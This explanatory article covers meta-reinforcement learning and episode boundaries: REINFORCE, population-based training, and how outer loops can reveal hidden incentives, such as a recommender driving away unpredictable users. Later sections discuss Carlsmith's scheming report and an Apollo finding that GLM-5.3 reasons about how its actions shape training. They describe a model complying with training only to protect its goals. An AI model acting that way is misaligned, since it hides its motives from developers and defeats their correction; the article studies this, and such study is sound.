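# Episode boundaries in meta-reinforcement learning: when training rewards an agent for shaping its later inputs

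## Learning in two loops, and what counts as an episode

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Meta-reinforcement learning adds a second, slower process that improves how the agent learns. Designers usually divide the agent's experience into episodes, such as a game of chess, a lap of a track, or a conversation. When an episode ends, the world returns to a starting state and another episode begins.

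The episode boundary often limits what training can teach, because the usual methods count only the rewards of the current episode. A second learning process can remove that limit if it judges the agent by results over many episodes. It can then favour an agent that accepts a worse result in one episode because doing so makes the inputs of a later one easier. This can happen even if nobody intended it. Whether it does depends on how a given design passes reward back to earlier behaviour, so we start with how this works within a single episode.

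### Returns and the policy gradient

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy, so the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters or weights, θ) determine how the agent behaves.

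An action that pays well now may cost reward later, so training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onward. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a game has two moves, cooperate and defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, while defecting changes neither. An agent that cooperates at the first step and defects at the second receives −1/2 and then 1. With γ = 0.9 its return is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, which is more than the 0 it would get by defecting twice. With γ = 0 its return is −0.5, so defecting twice is better. The two options give equal returns at γ = 1/2.

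Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls an agent with γ = 0 completely myopic, and interprets discounting as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. When a task ends at a known time, designers can set γ to 1, so that only the end of the episode limits which rewards count.

A policy gradient method changes θ directly so as to raise the expected return. The oldest and simplest, REINFORCE, lets the agent play an episode with its current policy and afterwards makes one adjustment for every action it took:

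$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\gamma^{k-1}\,G_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make action $a_k$ more likely in state $s_k$. The return $G_k$, counted from step k, determines how far θ moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the return is negative. The learning rate η scales every update, and $\gamma^{k-1}$ gives less weight to actions late in the episode. As a result, actions followed by more reward become more likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives nearly the same summary and adds that actions followed by low returns become less likely.

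If every return in a task is positive, the bare formula raises the probability of every action the agent takes, and raises it more for better actions. Most implementations therefore subtract a baseline from the return, typically the return the agent can expect from that state. An action then becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. Murphy shows that subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

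Suppose that in the game above one parameter θ governs the first move, that θ = 0 means an even chance of either move, and that the agent cooperated. The direction factor is then 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, no baseline and γ = 0.9, θ changes by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of cooperating rises from 50% to about 55%. With γ = 0, θ changes by −0.25 and the probability falls to about 44%. The agent, its experience and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so the updates differ only because different rewards count towards the first move.

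Researchers call this bookkeeping credit assignment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes it as finding the moments in a sequence of decisions that best explain the result. REINFORCE does it crudely. It credits an action with every reward from that action to the end of the episode, even rewards the action had no effect on, and with no reward after the end. An action's credit window is the period in which rewards can affect the update for that action, and in plain REINFORCE it closes when the episode ends.

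### The inner and the outer loop

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the two loops with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, so the robot must learn each customer's kitchen after delivery. Learning to cook from scratch there would take far too long and might damage the kitchen. The manufacturer could train the robot in one kitchen and hope that it adjusts to the next, or train it across many kitchens and keep whatever helps it learn a new one quickly.

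In that second scheme, the inner loop changes the robot's behaviour within a kitchen. The outer loop works more slowly, changing how the inner loop learns based on the inner loop's results. This needs more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also suits the robot to the kind of kitchen it trained in, so the robot may fail in a very different one.

Learning in the inner loop need not change the weights. A recurrent neural network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the newest input and the previous hidden state. The network chooses actions based on this state, so it can respond to things that happened many steps ago. The hidden state changes during both training and use, even when no training algorithm is updating the weights, and designers can reset it at any time.

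In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent agents on 20,000 two-armed slot machines with random payout odds, with a hundred pulls per machine. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the agents new machines. The agents worked out which arm paid better, and they lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the optimal method. These results are from the best five of a hundred training settings. When the researchers removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance. Because the weights were frozen, the agents could only have learned about the new machines through their hidden state.

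The same paper includes a version of an old experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He had monkeys choose between two objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced the pair after a number of tries. Practised monkeys guessed on the first try with each new pair and then chose correctly every time. Wang and colleagues used pictures instead of objects, and their successful agents also chose correctly from the second try on. With the better of two network designs, 43% of training runs reached top performance, compared with 26% for the other.

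A hidden state under a training algorithm is one of five ways to build the two loops that matter here:

- Selection among whole learners: several learners train side by side, and the outer loop overwrites the worst with copies of the best, as in the population-based training that *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines.
- Training a recurrent agent: the outer loop adjusts the weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the inner loop runs in the hidden state, the design of Wang and colleagues and of Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*.
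- Learning an initialisation: the inner loop takes a few gradient steps on a new task, and the outer loop looks for starting weights from which those few steps go far, as in MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning).
- Tuning meta-parameters: a conventional learner runs, and the outer loop adjusts settings such as its discount or its learning rate as it goes, as in the method STAC.
- Learning the update rule: the outer loop trains the formula that turns experience into weight changes, as in the methods LPG and MetaGenRL.

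Strictly speaking, a meta-parameter is any quantity that the outer loop sets, so MAML's starting weights and the weights of a learned update rule are meta-parameters too.

In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat MAML as the founding example of methods that adapt by gradient steps, and RL² as the founding example of methods that adapt by memory. Beck and colleagues also sort methods by how long the inner loop has to learn. MAML and RL² usually get a handful of episodes per task. LPG, MetaGenRL and STAC get hundreds or more, and STAC does all its learning in a single task. The number of episodes matters because behaviour in one episode might raise reward in later ones. An agent with two episodes per task crosses one boundary before it starts afresh, while a learner that tunes its own discount over a long training run may cross thousands.

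### Episode and trial

Counting episode boundaries requires an agreed definition of an episode, and researchers don't have one. When an agent pulls the arms of one slot machine a hundred times and then moves to a new machine, Duan and colleagues call the hundred pulls one trial of a hundred episodes, while Wang and colleagues call them one episode of a hundred trials.

Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed task. Their agent keeps its hidden state between episodes and loses it between trials. Wang and colleagues use the words the other way round. They draw a new task and reset the hidden state at the start of each "episode", which contains 5 to 150 "trials", depending on the experiment. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, which trained a large agent with a memory in a simulated 3D world, uses the words as Wang and colleagues do. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation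 in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets, and one to six trials of the same task make up an episode. The team explains in a footnote that it reversed Duan and colleagues' convention because "trial" then matches its use in research on human behaviour.

Surveys differ on what counts as an episode. Beck and colleagues follow Duan and offer "lifetime" as another word for a trial. They later restate the problem as one large task in which the agent cannot see which kitchen or slot machine it is facing, and there an "episode" is an entire trial. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) models each task as "an episode (or set of episodes)". Hoppmann and Scholz use "shots" to mean episodes of practice in a new task.

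| Source | One run, from start to termination | The series of runs in one task | When a recurrent agent's memory resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial | between trials |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode | at the start of each episode |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | trial | episode | between episodes |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime | between trials |

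The last column shows that in all four, memory lasts as long as the task does. But anyone who carries the wrong meaning of "episode" from one paper to the next will get an important fact backwards. As Wang and colleagues use the word, it is true that their agents' memory resets at every episode. That sounds as if nothing an agent learns in one run can reach the next, but some of those agents kept their memory through 150 pulls of the same machine.

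From here on, an episode is one run from a starting state to a termination signal, whatever word a cited paper uses for it. A trial is a series of episodes in the same task, after which the agent gets a new task. A lifetime is everything one learner does from its initialisation to its reset or the end of its training. For the robot chef, one meal could be an episode, and all its time in one training kitchen could be a trial. If the manufacturer wipes the robot's memory between kitchens, the inner learner's lifetime is a single trial. A learner that trains in only one task has no trial boundaries, and its lifetime is all of its training.

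In plain REINFORCE, the credit window ends with the episode. The outer loop has its own objective, which Beck and colleagues write in general form as the sum of the returns from a trial's episodes, excluding however many early episodes the designer wants to leave free for exploration. Depending on that choice, the outer loop may count only the last episode or everything from the first step on. The inner loop may receive the same rewards in either case, so knowing that it learns from reward one episode at a time isn't enough to determine what the outer loop rewards.

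## What an episode boundary does and does not cut off

When a chess program finishes a training game, four things usually happen together. The pieces return to their starting squares, and the program loses any memory it kept during the game. The training algorithm stops adding rewards to the return for that game's moves. It also stops tracing how the program's earlier computations affected its later ones. Designers can choose each of these separately, and in meta-learning they often keep some and drop others.

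### Four separate effects

For the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues, an episode boundary resets only the environment. When an episode in a maze ends, the agent goes back to the start of the same maze with its hidden state intact, and training maximises a return that includes the remaining episodes of the trial.

An agent can also lose its memory while its task continues. A designer could set a recurrent network's hidden state to zero halfway through a chess game and still credit the opening moves with the result. A language model working on a long task loses only part of its memory when the record of its work grows too long to keep in full. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports that training splits long records of an agent's attempts into compacted segments, so a single attempt can span several segments.

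The sum of rewards counted for a move can end while the environment keeps running. When the discount is 0, for example, the sum ends after every step. Because the environment doesn't reset each time, a move's effects still change the agent's later rewards, but those changes don't count towards the update for that move.

A later reward can affect the gradient for earlier behaviour in two ways. It can count towards the return used to reinforce earlier actions, as in REINFORCE, or the gradient can flow back through the agent's memory. Suppose an agent passes the exit of a maze in one episode, its hidden state comes to encode where the exit is, and it uses this to go straight there in the next episode. The training algorithm can work backwards from the successful later action, through the hidden state, to the weights that encoded the position, and adjust them so that the agent remembers exits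 better.

Designers often cut this backward calculation after a fixed number of steps to save computing power, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. The agent can still use its memory after the cut, but the update treats the contents as fixed and doesn't improve how the agent formed them. The return can still include rewards from after the cut, so the early action of walking past the exit may still get credit. Erasing a memory always ends the gradient through it, because later steps no longer depend on it.

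### When training rewards an agent for shaping later inputs

Training has per-episode myopia if it never favours giving up reward in one episode for reward in a later one. It can lose this property when the agent's behaviour in one episode changes something that still affects its inputs in a later one (a carry-over) and the credit window spans both episodes.

Training rewards an agent for shaping its later inputs only if its actions can affect those inputs and training credits the actions with the later rewards. Suppose a designer credits every move in ten chess games with the combined result of all ten. If the board and the memory reset between games, a move in the first game can't affect later games, so the other nine results only add noise to its update. A news site's recommender, by contrast, may slowly change its readers' tastes. But if training credits each recommendation only with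 the click that follows it, training doesn't reward the recommender for its effect on next year's readers, however large.

Suppose both conditions hold, and a behaviour reduces reward by c now but adds b in a later episode. The behaviour changes the undiscounted total reward over both episodes by b − c, and training favours it only when that change is positive.

An agent's actions in one episode can affect later episodes through what the agent remembers or through changes to the world. An agent that explores the side passages of a maze in its first episode loses time, but if the maze stays the same and the agent's memory lasts, it can be faster in the second. The exploration changes the agent's knowledge and leaves the maze as it was. An agent can also do worse in one episode to do better in a later one by changing something outside itself that will still be there, such as a user, a market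 or another learning program.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, contains a small model of the second kind. A simulated news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user visits, and the more loyal types visit more often. The recommender, a small neural network, puts an article in the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. The loyalty of that user's type then rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in the article's topic goes up.

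Training scores the recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Its choices can drive unpredictable users away or narrow what the others like. The paper calls a change that a learner causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be desirable. When a system warns drivers of a collision and they brake, its prediction turns out false, as its designers intend.

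Suppose an agent loses 20 points exploring a maze in one episode and gains 50 in the next as a result. Now suppose a recommender loses 20 points this week by showing articles that drive away its least predictable readers, and gains 50 next week because they are gone. If the credit window covers both periods, the return is +30 in each case, because it sums the rewards regardless of how the agent got them. So a designer who widens the window to encourage exploration also rewards the agent for changing its users, if it can change them.

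A complete reset of the environment would separate the agent's knowledge from its effects on the environment, because only the knowledge could then carry over. Outside a simulator, complete resets are rare. A company can delete a chatbot's record of a conversation, but the user still remembers it.

### The repeated-choice game

The same paper includes a much simpler game that isolates this kind of trade. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. The reward depends on that move and the current one:

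| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

These are the rewards of the two-move game described earlier, minus 1/2 at every step, which doesn't change how the moves compare. An agent that always cooperates will soon earn 0 per step, while one that always defects will earn −1/2.

The agent observes nothing, not even its own last move. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Each move can count as a one-step episode. The previous move carries over into it because the game never returns to a neutral state.

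How long must the credit window be before cooperation pays? The paper doesn't do this calculation, but it follows from the four payoffs. Take a window of T steps with a fixed starting state, and add up the rewards without discounting. An agent that always cooperates pays 1/2 at each of the T steps. It collects the extra 1 only T − 1 times, because the benefit of its last move arrives after the window has closed. Compared with always defecting, it therefore gains

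$$(T-1) - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{T-2}{2}$$

If the move before the window was a defection, the totals for the three shortest windows are:

| Steps in the window | Always cooperate | Always defect | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −3/2 | 1/2 |

The paper draws the first state at random, so the earlier move may have been cooperation. In that case, both totals rise by 1 and the advantage stays the same.

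The tie at two steps comes from comparing only constant policies. An agent that could count steps would cooperate until the last step of the window and then defect. This beats constant defection by (T − 1)/2, so it is better from T = 2 on. The agent in the game can't do this because it has no way to track which step it is on.

The fixed starting state matters more. If the window instead opens on agents that have been playing the same way for some time, the steady cooperator starts with the benefit of its own earlier move. Its total is then 0, against −T/2 for the steady defector, so it is ahead by T/2 even in a window of one step. In that one-step window, cooperating still lowers the agent's score by 1/2, without any later gain inside the window. But because the cooperator arrives in a better state, a process that compares whole agents by their latest scores can still favour it.

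### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues ask separately whether an incentive for a behaviour is present, whether it is revealed, and whether the learner pursues it. The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

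In the repeated-choice game, there is an incentive to cooperate when performance is measured over a long run. A discount of 0 is meant to hide that incentive from the agent. On the news site, there is an incentive to drive users away whenever some types are easier to predict than others. A recommender may never act on this incentive if its training ignores its effects on the user base. An outer loop that compares recommenders after those effects have occurred can reveal the incentive, even if the site and the measure of accuracy stay the same.

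This makes hiding an incentive more fragile than removing it. Changing users' tastes would gain nothing under any training method if those tastes really did reset. But if training only leaves the later gain out of the sum of rewards, someone who adds an outer loop to speed up learning may restore the incentive without noticing. Hiding incentives is still common and often useful. The paper compares it to withholding test data from a learner, which could improve its score by fitting its answers to that data but never gets the chance.

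Hiding an incentive also doesn't prohibit the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them as they are either. The paper argues that this is better than a rule against any change, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A recommender that never drives anyone away might have no incentive to do so, or it might have one but learn too poorly to work out how. The repeated-choice game avoids this problem because it is so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

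### Carlsmith's two kinds of episode

Identifying what a training process rewards requires deciding where an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two concepts of an episode. An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that the designers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about the action's consequences.

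If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update depends on anything that happens afterwards. It may be far shorter, but it may also be longer than the intuitive episode. Carlsmith gives the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. In the usual design, the network's internal computations at one token also feed into its predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts them to improve both the next prediction and the later ones. So even if someone calls each prediction an episode, the gradient crosses the boundaries between them, and training can pressure the model to prepare for later predictions.

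For reinforcement learning, Carlsmith uses a daily version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each day is an intuitive episode in which an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. After discussions with several researchers, he tentatively concluded that plain policy gradients favour taking, even though agents that give end up with far more points. On the first day, taking earns 1 point and giving earns 0, so the update favours taking. On the second day, the agent chooses between 11 and 10 points if the first day's agent gave, or between 1 and 0 if it didn't. The update favours taking in both cases, and no part of it rewards the policy that led to the better day.

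He described his understanding as hazy, but he worried that training might reinforce the policies that lead to good days, at least at first. This could happen if the agent doesn't know which sort of day it is in and the size of each update depends on how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected. With even odds of a good or a bad day, the agent expects 5 points from giving and 6 from taking. On a good day it gets much more than that whatever it does.

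His own numbers suggest that the inherited points don't push the agent towards giving on average. An agent that chooses each move half the time averages 5.5 points. On a good day, giving earns 10, which is 4.5 above that average, and taking earns 11, which is 5.5 above it. The update strengthens whichever move the agent makes, but it strengthens taking more. On a bad day, giving falls 5.5 below the average and taking falls 4.5 below it, so the update weakens giving more. The average push is towards taking on both kinds of day. The 10 inherited points don't change that direction, but they make the updates larger and noisier, and a lucky run of giving on good days could move the agent towards giving for a while.

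This holds when the agent draws today's move from its current policy and the update for that move uses only today's reward. It can fail with other algorithms. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each move, sometimes settles on cooperation in the repeated-choice game even with a discount of 0. Carlsmith therefore advises examining how a given training process works, and testing it, before assuming that an intuitive episode is the incentivized one.

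A reader of his report raised a more basic objection, that the idea of an incentivized episode is confused. By definition, only events before an update can cause it, but that doesn't settle what the update will make the model care about. Suppose designers could detect, inside a network, whether it cares about events after some date, and rewarded it for caring. Every update would depend only on past events, yet the process would train the model to care about the distant future. It would be odd to say that such training puts no direct pressure on the model to do so.

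Carlsmith partly anticipated this. He considers a company that rewards a model today for decisions that look likely to raise profits over several years. If the company judges well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. He accepts that it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards that goal, but he still classes the goal as beyond the episode because the updates depend on a forecast of the profits, not the actual profits. He expects such methods to become more tempting as tasks get longer, since nobody can wait a year for the result of each of thousands of training runs.

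The objection is a good one against inferring a model's goals from the length of its episodes, but it is weaker on the narrower question of where credit goes. In the company's case, the model gives up nothing now for a reward in a later episode, because it is rewarded immediately on the basis of the forecast. Training can therefore keep per-episode myopia in the strict sense and still produce a model that works towards results years away. The credit window limits which rewards can change an update, but it doesn't determine what goals the model learns.

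### Incentives and learned goals

A model may care about later episodes even if training never rewarded it for doing so. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within an episode might learn to want coins in that episode, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. If training never offers a choice between coins now and more coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and reward, so training doesn't favour either one. Carlsmith also doubts that goals come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve mathematical problems in five minutes may want the problem solved even after the five minutes are up.

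His main argument on the other side is that a model with such a goal gets less reward whenever it sacrifices the current episode to pursue it. The model might spend its five minutes writing an appeal for mathematicians to solve the problem sometime in the next century. That could be the better plan for getting the problem solved, but it gets no reward, so the update makes that behavior less likely. Designers can use this by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more later and training it to refuse.

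This argument also applies to longer episodes. A model trained on month-long episodes still gets no credit for anything that happens after the month, though Carlsmith suspects that practice in thinking a month ahead makes longer-term goals somewhat more likely. The argument is weaker for a model that understands its training. Such a model might turn down later coins because it sees that accepting them would lead training to change its goal. It would then keep its goal and still get the reward.

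There is some evidence that models can think about their training in this way. While reading transcripts of standard tests, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, they call this update-aware reasoning and define it as reasoning about how one's actions will influence training updates or behaviour beyond the current episode. In some cases, the model considered that a harmful action might be reinforced and so become more likely later. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

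The carry-over that the model describes is unusual because it runs through training. An action affects an update, the update changes the weights, and the weights affect what a later model does. But the transcripts don't show that training ever rewarded GLM-5.3 for using this route. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit instead grew out of the model's elaborate reasoning during reinforcement learning about how to get reward and about the setup it was in.

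In the reported examples, the model seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. The same reasoning could protect goals that the developers don't want. If it led a model to refuse a high-reward action, the model would receive less reward in the current episode, and an ordinary policy gradient update would make the refusal less likely. If it instead led the model to do what training rewards, in order to keep its goals unchanged, the update would reinforce that behaviour, and the developers couldn't tell from the reward alone why the model behaved that way.

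## Selection among whole learners

One way to build an outer loop is to train several learners side by side, stop the ones that do badly, and continue with copies of the ones that do well. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed this as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the training algorithm doesn't adjust itself. Researchers normally fix these settings before training and find good values by repeating the whole run many times. Population-based training changes them during a single run.

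### How population-based training works

The method repeats four steps:

1. Every learner trains with its own hyperparameters for T steps of the inner loop. T is the interval.
2. The outer loop gives each learner a score.
3. The worst 20% of the learners drop their weights and hyperparameters and take over those of learners in the best 20%.
4. The outer loop changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, for instance by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.

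In a population of ten learners, each round replaces two with copies of others. Each copy keeps training from the weights it received, so at first it acts just like the original. If the original had a learning rate of 0.1, the copy might continue with 0.12, and if the new rate works better, the next round may copy that learner.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained populations of 10 to 80 agents on video games. Each agent trained for 1 to 10 million steps between rounds, and its score came from the rewards of its last ten episodes. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, the best agents averaged 106% of human performance. When the same number of agents trained with randomly chosen settings that stayed fixed, the best averaged 93%.

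Better settings explain only part of this gain. When one agent found something useful by luck while exploring, copying its weights quickly passed the discovery on to others. In the DeepMind Lab experiments, copying weights without tuning the settings helped somewhat, though less than doing both.

More recent work suggests that copying is often the main benefit in reinforcement learning. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) found large gains without tuning hyperparameters. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) tested this more directly by training new networks from scratch with the best schedule of hyperparameters that a population had found. This worked about as well as the original population for image classification, but less well for reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that in such unstable settings it may be better to think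 of these methods as a way to train weights.

Population-based training matters for episode boundaries because its outer loop copies all of a network's weights on the basis of a single score, including weights that produce behaviors unrelated to that score. Gradient descent instead adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss.

### What a learner's score includes

The score also doesn't depend on how the learner achieved it. If a learner's past behaviour has made its present inputs easier, the learner scores higher and the outer loop is more likely to copy it.

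In the repeated-choice game, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Suppose a learner's score is its reward on the last step of each interval. If T is at least 2, a learner that always cooperates scores 0, because it also cooperated on the step before, and a learner that always defects scores −1/2. The cooperator wins by 1/2, however long the interval. If T is 1 and both learners start with the same previous move, the defector wins by 1/2.

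A score based only on the last step also ignores everything the learner gave up earlier. The steady cooperator gives up 1/2 on every step, including the last, so it wins by only 1/2.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives a more extreme example. A thousand agents play a hundred games of StarCraft each, learning as they go, and the trainers keep the agent that does best in the final game. This selection ignores the first 99 games, so it favours an agent that loses them all if this makes it slightly better in the hundredth. Since each game starts afresh, the benefit would have to come through the agent's learning. It might, for example, try strange openings and learn from the defeats. The inner loop still penalises the losses, so whether such an agent survives depends on whether the selection or the inner loop has the stronger effect.

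The outer loop can be short-sighted too. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that population based training is greedy and can do badly later in training as a result. Lowering the learning rate tends to raise a network's accuracy at once, so a population scored on its current accuracy lowers it early. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training because this gives better results in the end. The outer loop can reward a learner for a sacrifice whose benefit comes after the episode ends, but only if the benefit comes before the learner's score falls into the bottom 20% at the end of some interval.

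Theories of the method often leave out the state a learner inherits from its own past. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model how very large populations evolve. They write a learner's fitness as F(θ, h), a function of its current weights θ and hyperparameters h. This works if the score comes from a fixed set of test questions, because identical networks then always score the same. In the repeated-choice game, identical networks may score differently: a cooperator scores 0 if it cooperated on the previous step, but −1 if it has just replaced a defector. Describing that game would require a third argument, F(θ, h, s), where s is the state of the learner's environment at the time of scoring.

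### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike examined whether population-based training brings out such incentives, and reported the full results in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An early version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, with Shane Legg as a fourth author.

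One test used the repeated-choice game. Each learner had a single parameter θ, which determined its probability d of defecting. The researchers drew the starting values of θ from a normal distribution centred on 0, so about half the learners were initially more likely to cooperate than defect. The inner loop was REINFORCE with a discount of 0, and the learning rates started between 0.01 and 1. The outer loop copied θ and tuned the learning rate, using the reward on the last step of the interval as the score.

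The inner loop always pushes towards defection. Whatever the previous move was, defecting pays 1/2 more than cooperating, so with a learning rate of η the average change in θ per step is

$$\frac{\eta\, d(1-d)}{2}$$

in the direction of more defection. For a learner that chooses each move half the time, this is 0.125η. For one that defects only 10% of the time, it is 0.045η. The pull never changes direction, but it weakens as a learner becomes a steadier cooperator, which leaves more room for an outer loop to hold it there.

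Without an outer loop, the learners defected almost every time. With population-based training and the same rewards and discount, they often cooperated more than they defected. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common in the larger ones, which are more likely to contain a few learners with unusually good long-run results. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act. Both a large enough population and a short enough interval were necessary.

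The tuned learning rate could also have contributed. A cooperator that learns slowly takes longer to drift back to defecting, so the outer loop may favour low learning rates.

The other test is a supervised learning problem, so it has no rewards and no actions in the usual sense. At each step, a learner guesses two random numbers that are both 0 on average. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each number is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to guess.

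A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removes the variance of the first number, σ², from the next error. This lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is more than 1/4. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current error, and it did not reveal this incentive. With population-based training and a large population, the learners often guessed above 0.5. Nobody had set a discount. The learners were meant only to make good predictions, and the outer loop was meant only to tune their learning rate.

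### Why an interval of one step is enough

The learners in the game cooperated even when T was 1. This is puzzling because the outer loop then scores each learner on the reward for a single move, so its horizon is no longer than the inner loop's.

The explanation is that different learners arrive at that move in different states. Let p be a learner's probability of cooperating now, and let q be the probability that it cooperated on the step before. Its expected reward is

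$$q - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The inner loop treats the previous move as fixed, so raising p only lowers the reward there. But most learners' policies hardly change from one step to the next, so for them q is about equal to p, and the expected reward is about p/2 − 1/2, which rises with p. A learner that cooperates 80% of the time averages −0.1, while one that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4. The outer loop therefore tends to copy the first, even though cooperating on the latest step lowered its reward.

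Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call this exploiting a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A single reward is a noisy sign of how cooperative a learner is. A quarter of the time, a learner that chooses at random scores 1/2, which a steady cooperator never does. It scores −1 equally often. One round of selection may therefore favor either kind of learner, and the cooperators' advantage appears only over many rounds. This may be another reason why short intervals produced more cooperation.

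The paper's appendix illustrates the process with five learners that have no inner loop. All of them cooperate and earn 0 until learner 1 switches to defecting. After every step, the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. It copies only the policy, so a copy has to live with the previous move of the learner it replaced. The appendix follows the first two steps and then says that the cycle repeats. If we keep applying the payoffs, though, the defectors disappear:

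| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies 2 over 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies 3 over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies 3 over 1, which changes nothing |
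| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies 3 over 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | copies 3 over 2, which changes nothing |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | has nothing to improve |

Defecting is advantageous only while there is earlier cooperation to exploit. Learner 1 uses up its own cooperation in one step, and its copy uses up the cooperation learner 2 left behind.

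This explains why cooperation lasts, but not how it starts. If all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating, it earns −1 on its first step and the outer loop replaces it immediately. With an interval of two steps, it would survive to earn 0 on the second step, the best score in the population. In the experiments, the populations started out mixed, so cooperation didn't have to spread from a single learner.

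To test whether a longer horizon would be enough without this correlation, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the same parameter to increase the sum of the last T rewards. This outer loop doesn't select among learners, so it can't favour one for having inherited a better state than another. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. With T = 1, it credits each move with the same single reward as the inner loop, which only adds to the push towards defection.

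An outer loop can therefore undo myopia either by adding up rewards over a longer time or by comparing learners that have inherited different states. Checking only how many steps the outer loop's score covers misses the second case.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

If this correlation is what matters, an algorithm that detects it should be able to cooperate without any outer loop. To test this, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike used Q-learning with a discount of 0, so its estimate for each move was the average reward that had followed it. The learner usually made the move with the higher average, but 10% of the time it picked at random.

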